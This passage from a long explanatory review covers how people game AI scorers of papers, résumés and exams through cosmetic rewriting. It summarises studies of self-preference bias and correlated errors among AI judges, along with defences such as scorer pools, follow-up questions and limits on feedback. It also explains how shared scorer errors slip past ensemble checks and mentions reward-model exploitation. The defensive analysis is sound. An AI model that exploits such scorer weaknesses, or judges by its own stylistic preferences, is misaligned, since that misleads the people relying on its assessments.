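| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% |

More than half of the unedited papers ended with a different score, and rises were about as common as falls. Many of the 36% of papers in the last row whose scores rose after cosmetic editing would therefore have risen without it, so the difference between rises and falls is a better guide to the effect of editing. Rises outnumbered falls by 14 percentage points with cosmetic edits, while falls outnumbered rises by one point without editing. The gain is statistically clear but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

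Cosmetic editing raised the scores of rejected papers in 42% of cases and lowered them in 19%, compared with 33% and 24% for accepted papers. Chance doesn't explain the difference, since rescoring the rejected papers without edits produced slightly more falls than rises.

Allowing the model to invent evidence did not increase the gain. As many scores rose as with cosmetic edits, but more fell. The model rarely invented any evidence and mostly expanded the description of methods. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that safety training discouraged the model from fabricating evidence, or that the additions contradicted other parts of the paper and the reviewer marked them down.

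Hatzel and colleagues found no significant gain from the prompt modelled on Baumann and colleagues' by their strict standard, which required a probability below 0.1% that chance alone would produce such a result. The probability was 1.2%, which would pass the more common 5% standard, but the effect was tiny. This is not a straightforward failure to repeat the earlier result, because Hatzel and colleagues had removed the instructions that could lead to more than cosmetic changes, and those instructions may have produced much of the original gain. They also used a smaller model, local edits instead of a complete rewrite, and a coarser scale.

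Random variation does not explain the average gain of 0.45 points. Baumann and colleagues chose their papers at random, without regard to the first score, so chance should have lowered about as many scores as it raised. But because some scores would rise by chance, counting the papers whose scores went up would overstate how many the rewriting helped.

### Why repeated rewriting levels off

The gains evidently don't accumulate at 0.45 points per rewrite. Ten rounds of cosmetic editing had only a small effect in Hatzel and colleagues' experiment, whereas ten gains of that size would lift a paper from clear rejection to strong acceptance.

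Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Two Tickets are Better than One*, found the same levelling off with résumés. They had eight language models improve 50 résumés from people in the right occupation for a job and 50 from people in a different one. They told the models not to add facts and did not mention the job. The stronger models raised scores considerably. For a product manager's job, they raised the unqualified group's scores to the level of qualified applicants with unedited résumés. Weaker models made little difference, and some individual scores fell.

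A second rewrite barely changed the scores because the first had already given the résumé conventional wording and a standard layout. However, the scorer in these tests was a program that measures how similar the words in a résumé are to those in the job description. A language model may respond to other features, so this result alone does not show where gains from rewriting would stop with a language model as the scorer.

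Cohen and colleagues suggest that employers can use this levelling off by rewriting every résumé once and counting the higher of the two scores. This adds little for applicants who have already used a strong model, but gives the others most of the benefit of using one. In a simulation for a designer's job, half the applicants used GPT-4o and the others used nothing. The method raised the share of qualified applicants who were accepted from 22% to 38% and cut the gap between the two groups from 27 percentage points to one. The improvement was smaller for a management job.

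*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how repeated revision affects the scores language models give. The study simulated a conference with 100 real ICLR papers and a matching set written entirely by language models. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the papers from 1 to 10, and a model used the reviews to revise low-scoring papers. One revision raised the average score by 0.26 to 0.43 points, depending on the reviewer and on whether a person or a model had written the paper.

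Part of that gain could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Li and colleagues revised only the human-written papers that all three models had scored below 6. GPT-5.5 had given these papers an average of 4.99, compared with 5.44 for all 100. If 60% of the variation in its scores recurred on a second reading, the average for the selected papers would rise by about 0.18 without any revision, compared with the observed rise of 0.30. Regression to the mean does not explain the 0.27 rise in Gemini's scores after revision, because Gemini had originally scored the selected papers slightly above its average for all 100.

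Most of the papers that never reached the acceptance threshold were studies of what can go wrong with AI systems, such as audits for bias or analyses of model failures. Over five revisions, GPT-5.5's average score for this group fell from 5.00 to 4.75 and DeepSeek's fell from 5.60 to 5.15. Gemini's rose from 5.70 to 6.10 by the fourth revision, then fell to 5.75. Li and colleagues selected these papers because their scores had stayed low, which partly explains why the averages didn't rise steadily.

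In a separate comparison that avoids that problem, Li and colleagues paired papers about limitations with papers that proposed new methods and had received the same scores from human reviewers. All three models scored the papers about limitations 0.31 to 0.48 points lower. Rewriting can't remove a disadvantage that comes from a paper's subject, and a gain of 0.3 or 0.4 points from style would at most cancel it.

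### Models that prefer their own résumé summaries

An applicant who uses the same model as the employer may have a further advantage. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested this in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* with 2,245 résumés posted on a résumé-building website before language models became common. They removed the summary, the short self-description at the top of each résumé, and had several models write a new one from the rest. Each model then chose between its own summary and either the original or another model's.

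Xu and colleagues report that the major models were biased towards their own summaries by 67% to 82%. This figure is how often the model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the person's, so a bias of 82% means that it chose its own about 91% of the time and the person's about 9%. The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations and estimated that applicants who used the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own résumés.

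The description of the method confirms some readers' objection that the experiment altered only the summary and that the scoring model never saw the rest of the résumé. Xu and colleagues left out the rest because it was identical in the two versions, so any preference must come from the summary. This is a reasonable way to test whether a preference exists, but a poor guide to how much it matters in real screening. The median summary had 50 words, and an employer's system would normally read them together with the applicant's jobs, education and skills.

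The forced choice also makes a small preference look large. If a model consistently rated its own summary slightly higher, it would choose that summary every time, and the measured bias would be 100%. The same model might give the two complete résumés 80 and 81 points. In addition, a real screening system compares different people, whose qualifications usually differ more than two summaries of one person do.

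It is also unclear how much of the preference reflects quality. The models wrote their summaries from the whole résumé, and some of the human summaries were only a few words long. Xu and colleagues adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, and had 18 people judge pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. A large preference remained after the adjustments, but these measures can't capture everything that makes a summary useful.

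### Whether gains carry over to other scorers

Much of the advantage seems to come from using any language model, rather than the employer's in particular. When Xu and colleagues compared summaries by different models, DeepSeek-V3's bias toward its own summaries was 69% against LLaMA 3.3-70B's but only 28% against GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and LLaMA showed no consistent bias toward their own summaries over other models'. This suggests that an applicant who guesses the employer's model wrong often still gains an advantage over someone who writes without a model.

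Rewriting a paper with one model can also raise the score that another model gives it. Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting by OpenAI's models raised Claude's scores. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* that gains from superficial rewording partly carried over to other reviewer models and prompts. Hatzel and colleagues used the same model for editing and scoring, so they did not test whether gains carry over to other models.

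A gain that carries over to a second scorer doesn't show whether the paper improved or the rewrite benefited from a habit shared by many models, because either could produce it. If a rewrite makes a paper clearer, any competent reader should score it higher, whether or not the author has seen that reader's comments.

### The case that revision improves papers

Authors have long revised their papers in response to reviews, and people don't consider it gaming to fix a confusing paragraph. Two groups argue that revision guided by AI reviews improves papers in the same way, and one of them has asked human readers whether it does.

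In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for scoring criteria that predict how often other researchers will cite a paper. It then revises the text repeatedly to score higher on those criteria. The system can't edit tables of results, and its instructions forbid changes to the scientific content.

The human test used 364 pairs of papers, each an original and its revision. Three people who had a doctorate in a relevant field, or were working towards one, read each pair without knowing which version was which. A majority preferred the revision in 287 pairs, or 79%. The revisions received 813 of the 1,092 individual votes, or 74%. This is strong evidence that rewriting for a machine's score can also produce text that expert readers prefer.

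The comparison doesn't show whether the papers deserved higher scores as research. Readers chose the better of two versions, and a well-written account of a weak experiment would beat a badly written account of the same experiment and still deserve rejection. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that the system may have introduced small errors despite its instructions. If the two versions describe a method differently, a reader who has only the papers can't tell which description is accurate.

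*AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revised 30 ICLR papers, 25 of them rejected, in response to reviews. The system changed the code and ran new experiments as well as editing the text. It worked in five rounds and cost about $65 per paper. The reviewing model received only the current version each time, so it could not raise a score because the system had followed its earlier advice.

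The average score rose by 1.16, from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best revision of each paper. Vats and colleagues also used an outside AI reviewer, whose comments the system never received. Its scores rose by 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15, a little over half as much. They take the rise in both sets of scores as a sign of genuine improvement.

Both gains are overstated if the scores contain much random variation, because choosing the best of several revisions also favors scores that are high by chance. If repeated scores of an unchanged paper varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of five would average 0.58 points above the paper's usual score, which is nearly as large as the whole gain from the outside reviewer. Selection can't fully explain the gains, since the average score also rose over successive rounds under both reviewers, before anyone picked the best version.

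The outside reviewer is also a language model, so its agreement is limited evidence. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the scores of different AI reviewers correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Two AI reviewers may therefore agree because they both reward features that people do not. Their agreement does rule out a trick that works on only one model.

The kinds of weakness the system fixed are better evidence. Vats and colleagues count 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution, such as missing comparisons or weak experiments, as resolved, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea, such as a lack of novelty. This difference is to be expected from real revision, because new experiments can repair the first kind but not the second. A system that had only learned to please the reviewer might have made both kinds of criticism disappear. But this evidence applies to a process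 that does more research, and most applicants who use a chatbot only change the wording.

### How to tell improvement from gaming

Li and colleagues checked this more directly in the *LLM-REVal* experiment. They took 22 papers and their revisions and listed the objections that the AI reviewer had raised against the original but not the revision. Of these, 56 concerned things that rewriting can't provide, such as new comparisons. Two people examined the other 174 and found that the revisions had addressed 81, or 47%.

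Li and colleagues regard this as consistent with the higher scores. But the revisions had dealt with only about a third of the 230 objections that disappeared from the reviews. In the other cases, the reviewer dropped a criticism that still applied. Some of that is probably chance, because a language model that reviews the same paper twice will not list exactly the same faults. A shorter list of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a paper has improved.

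Li and colleagues compared human-written and machine-written papers and found that AI scores and expert opinion can disagree about which is better. They chose the 15 matched pairs in which the AI reviewer most favoured the machine-written paper, by about 0.8 points on average, even though the machine-written papers contained predicted results instead of real ones. Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science judged the pairs without knowing who had written what, and preferred the human-written paper in 57% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33%. These were the most extreme cases, with only 30 judgments, so they do not show how often such disagreements occur.

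A good test would have human experts score the original and the revision separately, on the criteria the organisation uses. No expert should see both versions or know which one they have. If the AI score rises by 0.45 points and the experts' scores rise by about as much, the revision has improved something they value. If the experts' scores hardly change, most of the gain comes from gaming the AI scorer. Separate scores for clarity and soundness would show what had changed, and someone who knows the original work should check that the revision is still accurate.

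Such a test needs a fair number of papers because human reviewers disagree a great deal. If the difference between two experts' scores for the two versions has a standard deviation of 2 points, about 155 papers are needed for the usual 80% chance of detecting an average gain of 0.45 at the 5% significance level. Hatzel and colleagues call for such a study but consider it almost impossible to repeat a real conference review with edited papers. Given Zhao and colleagues' 1,092 readings, a test outside the conference seems feasible.

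Gaming is easier to identify in résumés, where a higher score from rewording is gaming unless the original left out or obscured a relevant qualification. An employer can check whether the rewritten résumé contains any fact about the applicant that a careful reader could not have found in the original.

### What the authors could learn from the scorer

Most of these experiments gave the rewriting model far more help than a real applicant has. Baumann and colleagues, Hatzel and colleagues, and Li and colleagues gave it reviews from the same kind of AI reviewer that would score the revision. The systems of Zhao and colleagues and Vats and colleagues could also submit version after version and keep the best. A job applicant usually gets one attempt and sees neither a review nor the employer's prompt or rubric.

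Rewriting can raise scores much more when the rewriting model has the scoring criteria. On papers near the acceptance threshold, Zhao and colleagues' system raised its own predicted score by 3.33 points when the rewriting model was given the criteria, and by 1.24 points when it was told only to increase the paper's impact. Human readers judged only the complete system, so it isn't known whether they would have noticed the difference.

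Applicants can gain without access to the scoring program or even the job description. Cohen and colleagues gave their models neither, and the stronger ones still raised scores. Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers one paragraph at a time while preserving the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text.

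## Applying exposure limits and rotation to AI scorers

Testing programmes guard against leaks by limiting how many people see each item and by changing the item pool. An organisation could do something similar with AI scoring by keeping several scorers, drawing one at random for each submission and replacing them from time to time. Applicants who had learned the tendencies of one scorer would then often be scored by a different one. The protection depends on how much the scorers' tendencies differ.

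### The testing terms applied to scorers

| Adaptive test | AI scorer |
|---|---|
| Item | Scorer variant: one combination of model, prompt and rubric |
| Item pool | Scorer pool |
| Exposure rate: share of test takers who see an item | Share of submissions that a variant scores |
| Test overlap rate: average share of items that two people have in common | Chance that the same variant scores two submissions |
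| Retiring an item | Replacing a variant |

Scorers are much easier to use evenly than items. An adaptive test overuses some items because they reveal more about a given person. An organisation usually has no such reason to prefer one scorer for a given applicant, so it can draw from M variants with equal probability. Each variant then scores about 1/M of the submissions, without Sympson-Hetter parameters or running counts.

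The overlap formula also applies to AI scorers. If one scorer marks each submission, the test length is 1 and the overlap rate is the sum of the squares of each variant's share of submissions. Ten equally used variants give an overlap rate of 10%. If the organisation saves money by sending 55% of submissions to the cheapest variant and 5% to each of the other nine, the rate is 0.55² + 9 × 0.05², or 32.5%.

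A random draw is fair only if it doesn't matter to applicants which variant they get, just as rotation requires item pools that measure equally well. Language models differ widely in severity. In Baumann and colleagues' data, GPT gave papers an average of 7.3 out of 10 and Claude 6.1, while human reviewers gave 4.3. A random draw between the two models would give authors assigned to GPT an average advantage of 1.2 points, more than twice the average gain from rewriting a paper.

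An organisation can correct for this by having every variant score the same set of submissions and adjusting for the differences, much as test makers put new items on the scale of the old ones. It has to repeat this whenever it changes a model. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026) had several models grade the same oral exams at New York University in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades averaged 3.3 points out of 20 higher than Claude's. For the next group of students, a newer version of Gemini was only 2.0 points higher.

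### What an organisation can vary

Scorers that use different models or prompt wordings but the same stated criteria are meant to measure the same thing, whereas changing the rubric's weights changes what is measured. Suppose one candidate scores 9 for technical skill and 5 for communication, and another scores 6 and 9. With weights of 70% and 30%, the first candidate wins by 7.8 to 6.9. With equal weights, the second wins by 7.5 to 7.0. If the organisation picks the weights at random, chance decides which candidate gets the interview.

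Test makers avoid this problem with content rules, which give everyone the same mix of subjects even though the items differ. An organisation can similarly keep each criterion's weight fixed and vary only how the scorer assesses it. One variant might score communication from the applicant's description of a past project, and another from their explanation of why they want the job.

A changed rubric may also have less effect than the organisation intends. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested an AI scorer on two chatbots' answers from medical conversations, each paired with a criterion to check. When they reversed the criterion's meaning and left the answer unchanged, the scorer should have reversed its verdict, but it did so for only 17% of one chatbot's answers and 32% of the other's.

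Some of those unchanged verdicts may have been correct. For example, an answer that gives no dose for a drug fails both a criterion that asks for the right dose and one that asks for a wrong dose. The scorer was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and stronger models probably follow rubrics better. But an organisation that relies on different rubrics to make its variants differ should run the same check on its own scorer.

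Follow-up questions change the task. When an organisation asks applicants to explain their submissions, it measures understanding that the submissions alone do not show, as well as the quality of the written work.

### How much a scorer pool reduces gaming

Suppose an applicant adapts a submission to one variant, for example by rewriting it until that variant gives a high score. Part of the gain, C, comes from habits that all the scorers share. The rest, S, comes from habits of that variant alone. The applicant gains C + S if that variant scores the submission and only C if another one does. With an equal chance of each of M variants, the expected gain is

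(1/M) × (C + S) + ((M − 1)/M) × C = C + S/M

If C and S are both 0.6 points, the expected gain is 1.2 points with one scorer variant, 0.9 with two, 0.72 with five and 0.66 with ten. It never falls below 0.6, however many variants the organisation adds. Two variants achieve half of the possible reduction, and ten achieve 90%.

If the organisation scores every submission with all ten variants and averages the results, the gain is again 0.66. This takes ten times as many scoring runs as a random draw, but every applicant who games the same variant gains the same amount. With a random draw, one in ten gains 1.2 and the others gain 0.6.

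The calculation assumes that the applicant has adapted to only one variant. An applicant who has adapted to m of the M variants, with tricks that don't interfere with each other, has an expected gain of C + S × m/M. Adapting to five of the ten variants raises the expected gain to 0.9, and adapting to all ten raises it to 1.2, the same as without a pool.

Rotation also reduces only S. If an organisation replaces its only scorer, the gain falls from 1.2 to 0.6. If it already draws from ten variants and replaces the one the applicant has studied, the gain falls only from 0.66 to 0.6. An organisation that already uses either variants or rotation well therefore benefits little from adding the other.

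The size of C in practice is uncertain, but evidence that rewriting for one model raises the scores of others suggests it is substantial. Some of that shared gain may reflect real improvement, which an organisation would want every scorer to reward.

### How many independent scorers a pool contains

Several research groups have measured how far language models make the same mistakes, usually by having a panel of models judge the same items. They express the result as the number of fully independent scorers that would be equally useful. If each of M scorers has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have an average correlation of ρ (rho), the variance of the panel's average error is

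σ² × (1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M

Independent scorers would have a variance of σ²/M. The effective number of independent scorers is therefore

M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

With nine scorers and ρ = 0.5, this is 9/5, or 1.8. With a hundred scorers it is 1.98, and adding more can never raise it above 1/ρ, which is 2.

In a simple case, the effective number of scorers also measures how much a pool reduces gaming. Suppose an applicant writes many equally good versions of a submission and keeps the one that a particular scorer rates highest. If the scorers' errors are normally distributed with the same spread, a gain of G from that scorer comes with an expected gain of ρG from any other. So C is ρG, S is the rest, and C + S/M equals G divided by the effective number of scorers. In the earlier illustration, half the gain is shared, so ρ is 0.5, and nine scorers reduce the gain from 1.2 to 1.2/1.8, or 0.67.

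Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how one sentence relates to another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that nine independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

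Using models from different companies helped little. The correlation averaged 0.39 between families and 0.44 within them, and the most similar pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the options and adding randomness to the answers left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. In each of these tests, all nine models received the same new instructions, so the results don't rule out a benefit from giving different models different prompts.

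Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, came closer to testing that. They had five downloadable models choose the better of two chatbot answers, once by comparing the answers directly and once by rating them separately. The resulting ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. On average, pairs of judges that used different methods shared as many errors as pairs that used the same method.

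They also tested stronger commercial models. On 400 pairs of answers that all the models judged by direct comparison, the results were:

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
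| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The commercial models made few mistakes but often made the same ones. Adding the weaker open models doubled the effective number of judges, because strong and weak models shared few errors. But the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On another dataset about the safety of answers, the mixed group's vote was the most accurate, at 71%.

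Evidence from hiring points to even higher correlations. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation of errors was about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models are equivalent to only 1.5 independent ones. Errors were more strongly correlated between the more accurate models.

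### Why the correlation must be between errors

Scores can be highly correlated because the scorers are accurate. Two perfect scorers' scores would have a correlation of 1, but there would be no errors for applicants to exploit. Suppose the quality of submissions has a variance of 1 and each scorer adds independent errors with a variance of 0.25. The scores of any two scorers then have a correlation of 1/1.25, or 0.8. If an organisation puts 0.8 into the formula, it will conclude that nine scorers are equivalent to 1.2 independent scorers, when they are equivalent to nine because their errors are independent.

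In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of invented candidates for 76 occupations. They compared each model before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Post-training made the models' choices much more similar and raised the share of applicants whom all ten rejected from 5.6% to 17.3%.

Much of the extra agreement probably came from closer attention to skills and fields of study, which an employer would want. But post-training also made eight of the ten models less likely to choose older applicants, and averaging the models would not remove a bias they share. The correlation between their choices doesn't show whether they agree because of relevant qualifications or because of a shared bias.

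To measure errors, an organisation needs outside evidence of quality, such as ratings by human experts. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every scorer gives an extra half-point to applications with a certain phrase, the scores look exactly as they would if those applications were half a point better.

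Disagreement between AI scorers reveals only some attempts to game them. Many organisations might send a submission to a person only when the scorers disagree. This catches some submissions that exploit one scorer's weaknesses, but a submission that exploits a weakness they all share raises every score together, so no person reviews it.

Human ratings also contain errors, which can make the AI scorers look more alike than they are. If a human rater marks an application too low, every AI scorer appears to have marked it too high. If the AI scorers' errors were independent and the human rater's errors were just as large, the measured correlation would be 0.5 instead of zero. Part of the 0.65 that Kim and colleagues found may therefore come from errors in the human ratings.

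Measuring two AI scorers' errors against the same human rating can create a false correlation, because the rater's mistakes affect both measurements. To avoid this, the organisation can have two people rate each submission independently, then measure one scorer's errors against the first rating and the other's against the second. This works because the two raters' mistakes are not systematically related. Two language models are a poor substitute for the human raters, since they may share errors with each other and with the scorers.

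A correlation from ordinary submissions may also be a poor guide to gaming, because applicants look for whatever raises scores, including quirks in a scorer that rarely affect ordinary applications. A fairer test would have people adapt submissions to one scorer, then compare the gains on that scorer with the gains on the others and in experts' ratings.

### Practice on public models

A test item can leak only after someone has seen it, but a coaching firm can have a commercial model score thousands of practice applications before the organisation first uses that model. Limiting the share of submissions that the model scores does not prevent this.

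Rotation is also less effective for AI scorers than for test items. A newly written item is unknown to everyone outside the programme, but a new commercial model usually becomes available to applicants and organisations at about the same time. Replacing the model makes applicants repeat their practice, but it does not give the organisation a scorer that nobody has seen.

An organisation can keep its prompt and rubric private, but applicants can guess at them. If errors come mainly from the model, as Kohli's tests with reworded prompts suggest, a trick that works with a guessed prompt will often work with the real one. The organisation could train a private model, but if it starts from a public one, the private version may make many of the same errors.

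Practice also lets applicants try many versions. Afrin and Shihab show that the possible gain from choosing the highest-scoring version grows with the number of versions, but more and more slowly. Suppose all the versions are equally good and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 10 versions will score 1.54 points too high, and the highest-scoring of 100 will score 2.51 too high. Averaging nine scorers with ρ = 0.5 reduces these figures by about a quarter, to 1.15 and 1.87. An applicant who practises with 100 versions on all nine scorers therefore still gains more than one who tries 10 versions on a single scorer.

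Research on training language models has found the same limit. Developers often train a language model to score well with a reward model, which predicts what people would prefer, and the language model can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports that using several reward models makes this harder but does not prevent it when they share error patterns. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of reward models, so using four times as many halves the loss. This result does not extend to mistakes that all the reward models share.

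The benefit of averaging can be small. Afrin and Shihab had five scorers choose among up to 32 answers for each school mathematics problem. Together, the five overrated the chosen answer less than single scorers did, but they picked a correct answer only about three percentage points more often. None of the more elaborate ways of combining their scores was clearly better than a plain average.

### Applicants choose what they submit

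A test taker can't choose which items appear, so someone who has memorised 20 items from an evenly used pool of 400 will on average meet one of them in a 20-item test. An applicant who has learned 20 things that a scorer rewards, however, can put all of them into one application.

Many employers may use the same few commercial models, whereas test items belong to one programme. An applicant may therefore be able to use what they learn from one employer's decisions, or from practice for one job, in their next application, even if no single employer has exposed its scorer much.

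The small number of strong models also limits the pool of scorers. A testing programme can write hundreds of new items, but an organisation that wants an accurate scorer depends on models from a few companies. It can create many variants by giving these models different prompts, but the variants may not be very independent of one another.

The drawback of adding weaker models depends on how the organisation uses them. In Hossain and colleagues' results, a majority vote of the eleven judges was right 91.5% of the time, but all eleven had to judge every pair. If one judge is drawn at random for each pair, the expected accuracy is the average of the eleven, 78%. A random draw among GPT, Claude and Grok would be right 92% of the time, but with much less variety among the judges.

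### Withholding specific rubrics

An organisation can still keep particular questions and their detailed rubric secret, as a testing programme does with its items, while publishing its general criteria so that honest applicants know what to cover. A research foundation might announce that it values careful planning, then ask applicants what they would do if their first experiment failed. Its rubric would list the specific problems that someone who understood the proposed experiment should anticipate.

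Public practice is less useful against such a rubric because the applicant doesn't know what the scorer will look for. Zhao and colleagues' system for revising papers gained far more with the detailed criteria than with only a general aim. A chatbot can still guess many of the points in a predictable rubric, so the method works best when a good answer depends on details of the applicant's own work.

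Ordinary exposure control then becomes useful again. The foundation can write a pool of questions, each with its own rubric, give different applicants different questions, and retire a question once answers to it circulate. It also has to keep its feedback from revealing the rubric.

### Fresh follow-up questions

Follow-up questions go further, because the applicant doesn't know the question until it is time to answer. In *Explain Your Code*, Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, describe an AI examiner that questioned 247 students at Bar-Ilan University about programs they had submitted. Each exam had three questions and 16 minutes of answering time, in writing. It worked as follows:

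1. Before each exercise, the system proposed topics, and the teachers removed about 15% of them as unsuitable. Each exercise used between 20 and 43 topics.
2. For each student, ordinary software drew a short list of topics at random, avoiding repeats and topics that would overlap.
3. A language model chose a topic from the list, read the student's program and wrote a question about particular lines of it.
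4. The model scored the answer from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more led to a harder question, and 2.5 or less to an easier one.

This is close to an adaptive test, with topics as the items. With three questions per exam and all topics used equally often, each topic has an exposure rate of 15% in a pool of 20, or 7% in a pool of 43. Twenty students who shared their topics would together know roughly 96% of the smaller pool and 76% of the larger one. The first question was always of medium difficulty, so medium topics probably appeared more often than the rest, just as an adaptive test overuses items near its starting point. Each exam was also open for at least three weeks, which gave students time to pass topics on.

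However, knowing a topic in advance helps a student less than knowing a test item. One topic was the line of a program that creates four child processes. A student who hears about it still has to explain how their own program does this and whether it checks for failure. The best way to prepare is to study the program, which improves the understanding the exam is meant to measure.

A model can generate many differently worded questions about the same topic, so an organisation should track topics instead of wording. Test makers face the same issue with software that generates many versions of an item from one template. The organisation can apply the methods for limiting item use to topics almost unchanged. It can cap each topic's exposure rate, rotate the topics and watch for a sudden rise in scores on any of them.

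Ordinary software, rather than the AI model, has to make the random draw. Ipeirotis and Rizakos gave their AI examiner a list of eight case studies and told it to pick one at random. In the first week, it chose the same case in six of seven exams. After they removed that case, it chose another in 14 of the next 22. When software made the draw for the next group of students, all eight cases appeared, and the most common came up in 22% of exams. A student who can predict the case can prepare an answer, even if the model makes up new questions about it.

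Follow-up questions also give applicants less opportunity to search for a high-scoring answer. An applicant may rewrite an application 100 times before submitting it, but has only a few minutes and one attempt at each follow-up. Applicants may still be able to exploit biases in the AI scorer, for example by giving every answer the same confident structure.

Sarne and colleagues reduced one such risk, that well-written code would make weak answers look better, by using separate graders. One model scored the program without seeing the exam, and another scored the exam without direct access to the program. The two scores were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.07, while the exam score had a correlation of 0.42 with students' average grades in their degree. These results suggest that the exam measured something relevant that the submitted code did not show, but they don't establish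 that human examiners would have given the same scores.

The language models cost no more than $1.37 per exam. Applicants at home are harder to supervise. The students in Sarne and colleagues' course were recorded in a room as they took the exam, and those at New York University recorded themselves. Without some supervision, an applicant can paste each question into a chatbot and copy out the reply. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes a prototype that asks four or five questions to check whether a student wrote an essay, and it would have the same weakness if the student answered unsupervised.

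Live questions can also introduce new score differences unrelated to what is being assessed. In the New York exams, which were spoken, 83% of survey respondents in the first group and 63% in the second found the AI exam more stressful than a written one. One student said the difficulty was sometimes "in articulating my thoughts under pressure in English" rather than in knowing the material. That difficulty may be relevant to a job that requires quick spoken explanations, but it could lower the score of a research grant applicant who understands the project well.

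## Limiting feedback and repeat attempts

An organisation can't stop applicants from practising on public models, but it can limit how much they learn from each real attempt and how many attempts they get. Both limits also disadvantage honest applicants, and the law increasingly sets a minimum for what an organisation must tell those it rejects.

### What each attempt reveals

An accept-or-reject decision gives an applicant at most one bit of information, which is the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the organisation accepts 10% of applicants, the average is only 0.47 bits, because most people get the rejection they expected. A score from 0 to 100 gives up to 6.7 bits. Written comments have no fixed limit, and one comment can identify the exact feature that lowered the applicant's score.

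One bit teaches a single applicant very little, but a coaching firm can combine the results of many clients. Suppose a firm gives half its clients a new way of opening a cover letter and compares the two groups. The new opening raises scores by a quarter of a standard deviation, which lifts the acceptance rate from 10% to 15%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, the firm needs roughly the following number of clients:

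| What each client learns | Most information per client | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 1 bit | 1,370 |
| One of seven grades, each a standard deviation wide | 2.8 bits | 570 |
| Exact score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | 520 |
| Comments that mention the opening | no fixed limit | as few as one |

Withholding scores makes the firm's work less than three times harder. Rounding them hardly slows the firm, because clients' scores vary so much that the group average still shifts even when each score is rounded.

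Applicants can also learn from those who were accepted. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) models applicants who imitate the accepted people they can observe. Some see fairly complete profiles of similar successful applicants, and others only a few prominent ones. Even an organisation that gives no feedback reveals something about its rule through the people it accepts.

### Repeated use of one evaluation set

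Machine learning researchers have worked out mathematically how much people can learn from repeated scores. Developers test a model on a holdout set, data with known answers that they did not use to train it. The first score is a fair estimate of how the model will do on new data. But if the developers adjust the model after every score, they gradually fit it to chance features of that set, and the score rises even if the model has not improved.

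*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows why giving developers short answers limits the risk of misleading scores when they reuse a holdout set. If everything they have learned from the set fits into k bits, it can have led them to at most 2ᵏ different models. If a model chosen in advance has a probability β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the developers' model gets one is at most 2ᵏ × β.

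Suppose the set has 4,000 examples and a score is misleading if it is off by more than five percentage points. A standard bound puts β at about four in a billion. After 20 yes-or-no answers, the risk is still at most about 0.4%. After 28, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Their method, Thresholdout, can answer far more questions because most of its answers reveal almost nothing:

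1. The developer submits a model.
2. The program compares the model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout set.
3. If the difference is below a threshold, such as 0.01 plus a little random noise, the program returns the training score. The developer already knows this score and learns only that the two roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the program returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
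5. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

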